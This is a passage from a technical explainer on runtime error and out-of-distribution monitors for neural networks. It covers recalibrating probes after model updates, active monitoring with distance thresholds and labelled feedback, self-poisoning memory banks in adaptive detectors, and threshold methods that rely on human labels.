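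Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again. Duan repaired the probes by realigning the new model's activations with the old model's. This method needs no labels and worked in all 111 cases that required repair.

Realignment with the old activations is not enough for an error monitor, because an update can correct outputs that used to be wrong, whereas a harmful prompt is still harmful. If developers retrain a network on foggy images until it recognises pedestrians in fog, a realigned monitor could go on rejecting those images, and the system would gain little from the retraining. Developers therefore have to run the new network on labelled images, find out which outputs are now correct, and refit both the monitor and its threshold to the results. They can reuse the labels, so this mainly takes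 computing time unless the network has to work in conditions for which no labelled images exist.

### Active monitoring

Kueffner and colleagues propose a system that collects new labels during operation and updates itself, which they call active monitoring. It starts from the box monitors described earlier but replaces the yes-or-no check with a distance. For activations p and a cluster with centre c and radius r, the distance is

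d = max over i of |c_i − p_i| / r_i,

where i runs over the monitored dimensions. The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class and starts with a threshold of 1, which is roughly the edge of the box. In the earlier example with two neurons, taking the middle of each box as its centre, the near miss at (0.21, 0.8) has a distance of 1.2 and the point at (0.6, 0.7) has a distance of 9.

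The system then runs as follows:

1. If the distance is within the threshold, the monitor accepts the network's answer.
2. If not, a person labels the image, and the system adds it to the training data.
3. If the network was right, the rejection was a mistake. Once fewer than 90% of the rejections are justified, the system recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold for the class.
4. If the image belongs to a new class, the system waits until it has enough examples, by default 5% of the average number of training images per class. It then retrains the network to recognise the class and builds a new monitor. It also retrains if accuracy falls below 95% of its original level.

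When a correct answer has distance d and the current threshold is t, the new threshold is

t + (d − t) × n* / n,

where n is the number of labelled images of that class and n* is the number needed to learn a new class. If n is twice n*, a correct answer at distance 1.2 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.1. The adjustments become smaller as labels accumulate, so that a single odd image has less effect.

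Kueffner and colleagues tested this on five image collections. They initially trained each network on about half of the classes, and a person could label at most 5% of the images, or 10% for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The table compares the precision of four monitors within this system. Only the distance monitor adjusted its own threshold. The last two columns show the accuracy of the retrained network and of a network trained on all classes from the start.

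| Images | Labels allowed | Distance monitor | Box monitor | Softmax score | Random rejection | Accuracy, retrained in operation | Accuracy, trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 81% | 60% | 71% | 48% | 97% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000 | 74% | 54% | 70% | 50% | 79% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 41% | 54% | 79% |
| GTSRB | 1,960 | 67% | 70% | 75% | 29% | 87% | 88% |
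| EMNIST | 11,280 | 81% | 71% | 69% | 39% | 71% | 86% |

The distance monitor had the highest precision on four of the five collections, and the system learned most of the missing classes. On the GTSRB traffic signs, for example, it started with 22 of the 43 classes and reached as many as 37. The retrained networks were often much less accurate than networks trained normally on all classes. Kueffner and colleagues intend them to assist the monitoring, not to replace the original network.

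These precision figures depend on errors being unusually common. At the start, about half of the images belonged to unknown classes, so even random rejection was right about half the time. If the distance monitor kept its average ability to separate the MNIST images but only 1% of the network's answers were wrong, its precision would be about 4% or 5%. A person would then have to label more than 20 images to find one error. Kueffner and colleagues leave rare novelties to future work. They also assume that a person can label images in real time, which is impossible in a moving car, although a fleet operator could have the images labelled later in batches.

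The same distance can help when developers train the network. Kueffner and colleagues added it to the training loss, which packs the activations of each known class more tightly and leaves more room between classes. The monitor then usually caught more new classes while the network's accuracy stayed about the same, but on some datasets it also rejected more correct answers. They did not test images with fog or other covariate shifts, more of which might fall outside the tighter clusters.

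### How an adapting monitor can learn to accept errors

Active monitoring collects labels only for rejected images. A false rejection raises the threshold, but no person sees an error that falls below it, so nothing lowers the threshold until the system rebuilds the monitor. The accuracy check also relies on rejected images, so it misses the same errors. If the network begins to make confident errors of a new kind, the monitor can keep accepting them while its precision looks good.

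The danger is greater when a monitor adapts without any labels. Some recent detectors keep a memory bank of images from operation, choose its contents by their own decisions and compare each new image with it. If a bank of familiar examples takes in an unknown object, similar objects will look more familiar and more of them will enter the bank. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, models this feedback. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries in the bank, and suppose the next entry is wrong with probability a + bρ. If b is below 1, the share of wrong entries settles at

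ρ = a / (1 − b).

With a = 0.045, that is 9% for b = 0.5 but 90% for b = 0.95. If b is 1 or more, the bank eventually fills with wrong entries.

Balachandran tested 96 combinations of data and network, covering images, text and documents, and measured values of b just below 1. When unknown inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, detectors with a bank of familiar examples lost 0.026 in AUROC on average relative to unchanged detectors. Detectors with a bank of unknown examples lost 0.163, because familiar inputs came to make up more than 90% of the bank. Such a detector flags ordinary inputs as suspicious and discards correct answers.

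A detector left unchanged can also reject too many familiar inputs. Detectors calibrated on training data to reject 10% of familiar inputs rejected 19.4% of them in the test. To counter the feedback, Balachandran adds an example to the memory bank only on the evidence of a reserve of trusted data that new inputs cannot alter. This kept the share of wrong entries at or below 11.1%, but the bank did not improve detection. Adjusting the threshold was more useful than adding to the bank.

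Without labels, even the threshold can be adjusted only to a limited extent, because a gradual change in familiar inputs can produce exactly the same data stream as the arrival of unknown objects that resemble unusual familiar ones. Balachandran proves that if unknown objects make up 5% of the stream in the second case, a method that holds false rejections to 10% in the first can catch at most 69% of them. Fog creates the same ambiguity for an error monitor.

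Labelling some accepted inputs closes this gap. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) introduced a method in which people label every rejected input and a small random share of accepted ones. If they check 1% of accepted inputs and find three unknown objects, the monitor has probably accepted about 300. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) use such labels to update the score as well as the threshold. They choose the loosest threshold at which the estimated share of unknown inputs that the monitor accepts, plus a margin for sampling error, stays below a limit such as 5%.

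Their guarantee holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same, and the system can temporarily exceed the limit after a change. The guarantee also requires a lot of labelling. With 100 possible thresholds and 95% confidence, the published formula permits no threshold under a 5% limit until people have identified at least about 27,000 unknown inputs. The algorithm starts by rejecting every input, so the system delivers no answers until the algorithm finds a permitted threshold.

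Yamada and colleagues' labels record whether an input is known or unknown, not whether the network's output is right, and they measure how often the monitor accepts familiar inputs on a fixed set collected before release. Their method therefore doesn't count the correct outputs that the monitor rejects in new conditions. If people instead marked a sample of outputs as right or wrong, developers could estimate both missed errors and false rejections during operation. The rejected outputs could be sampled too, because a car that records ten images per second and rejects a tenth of them would produce 3,600 images an hour if people had to label every rejection.
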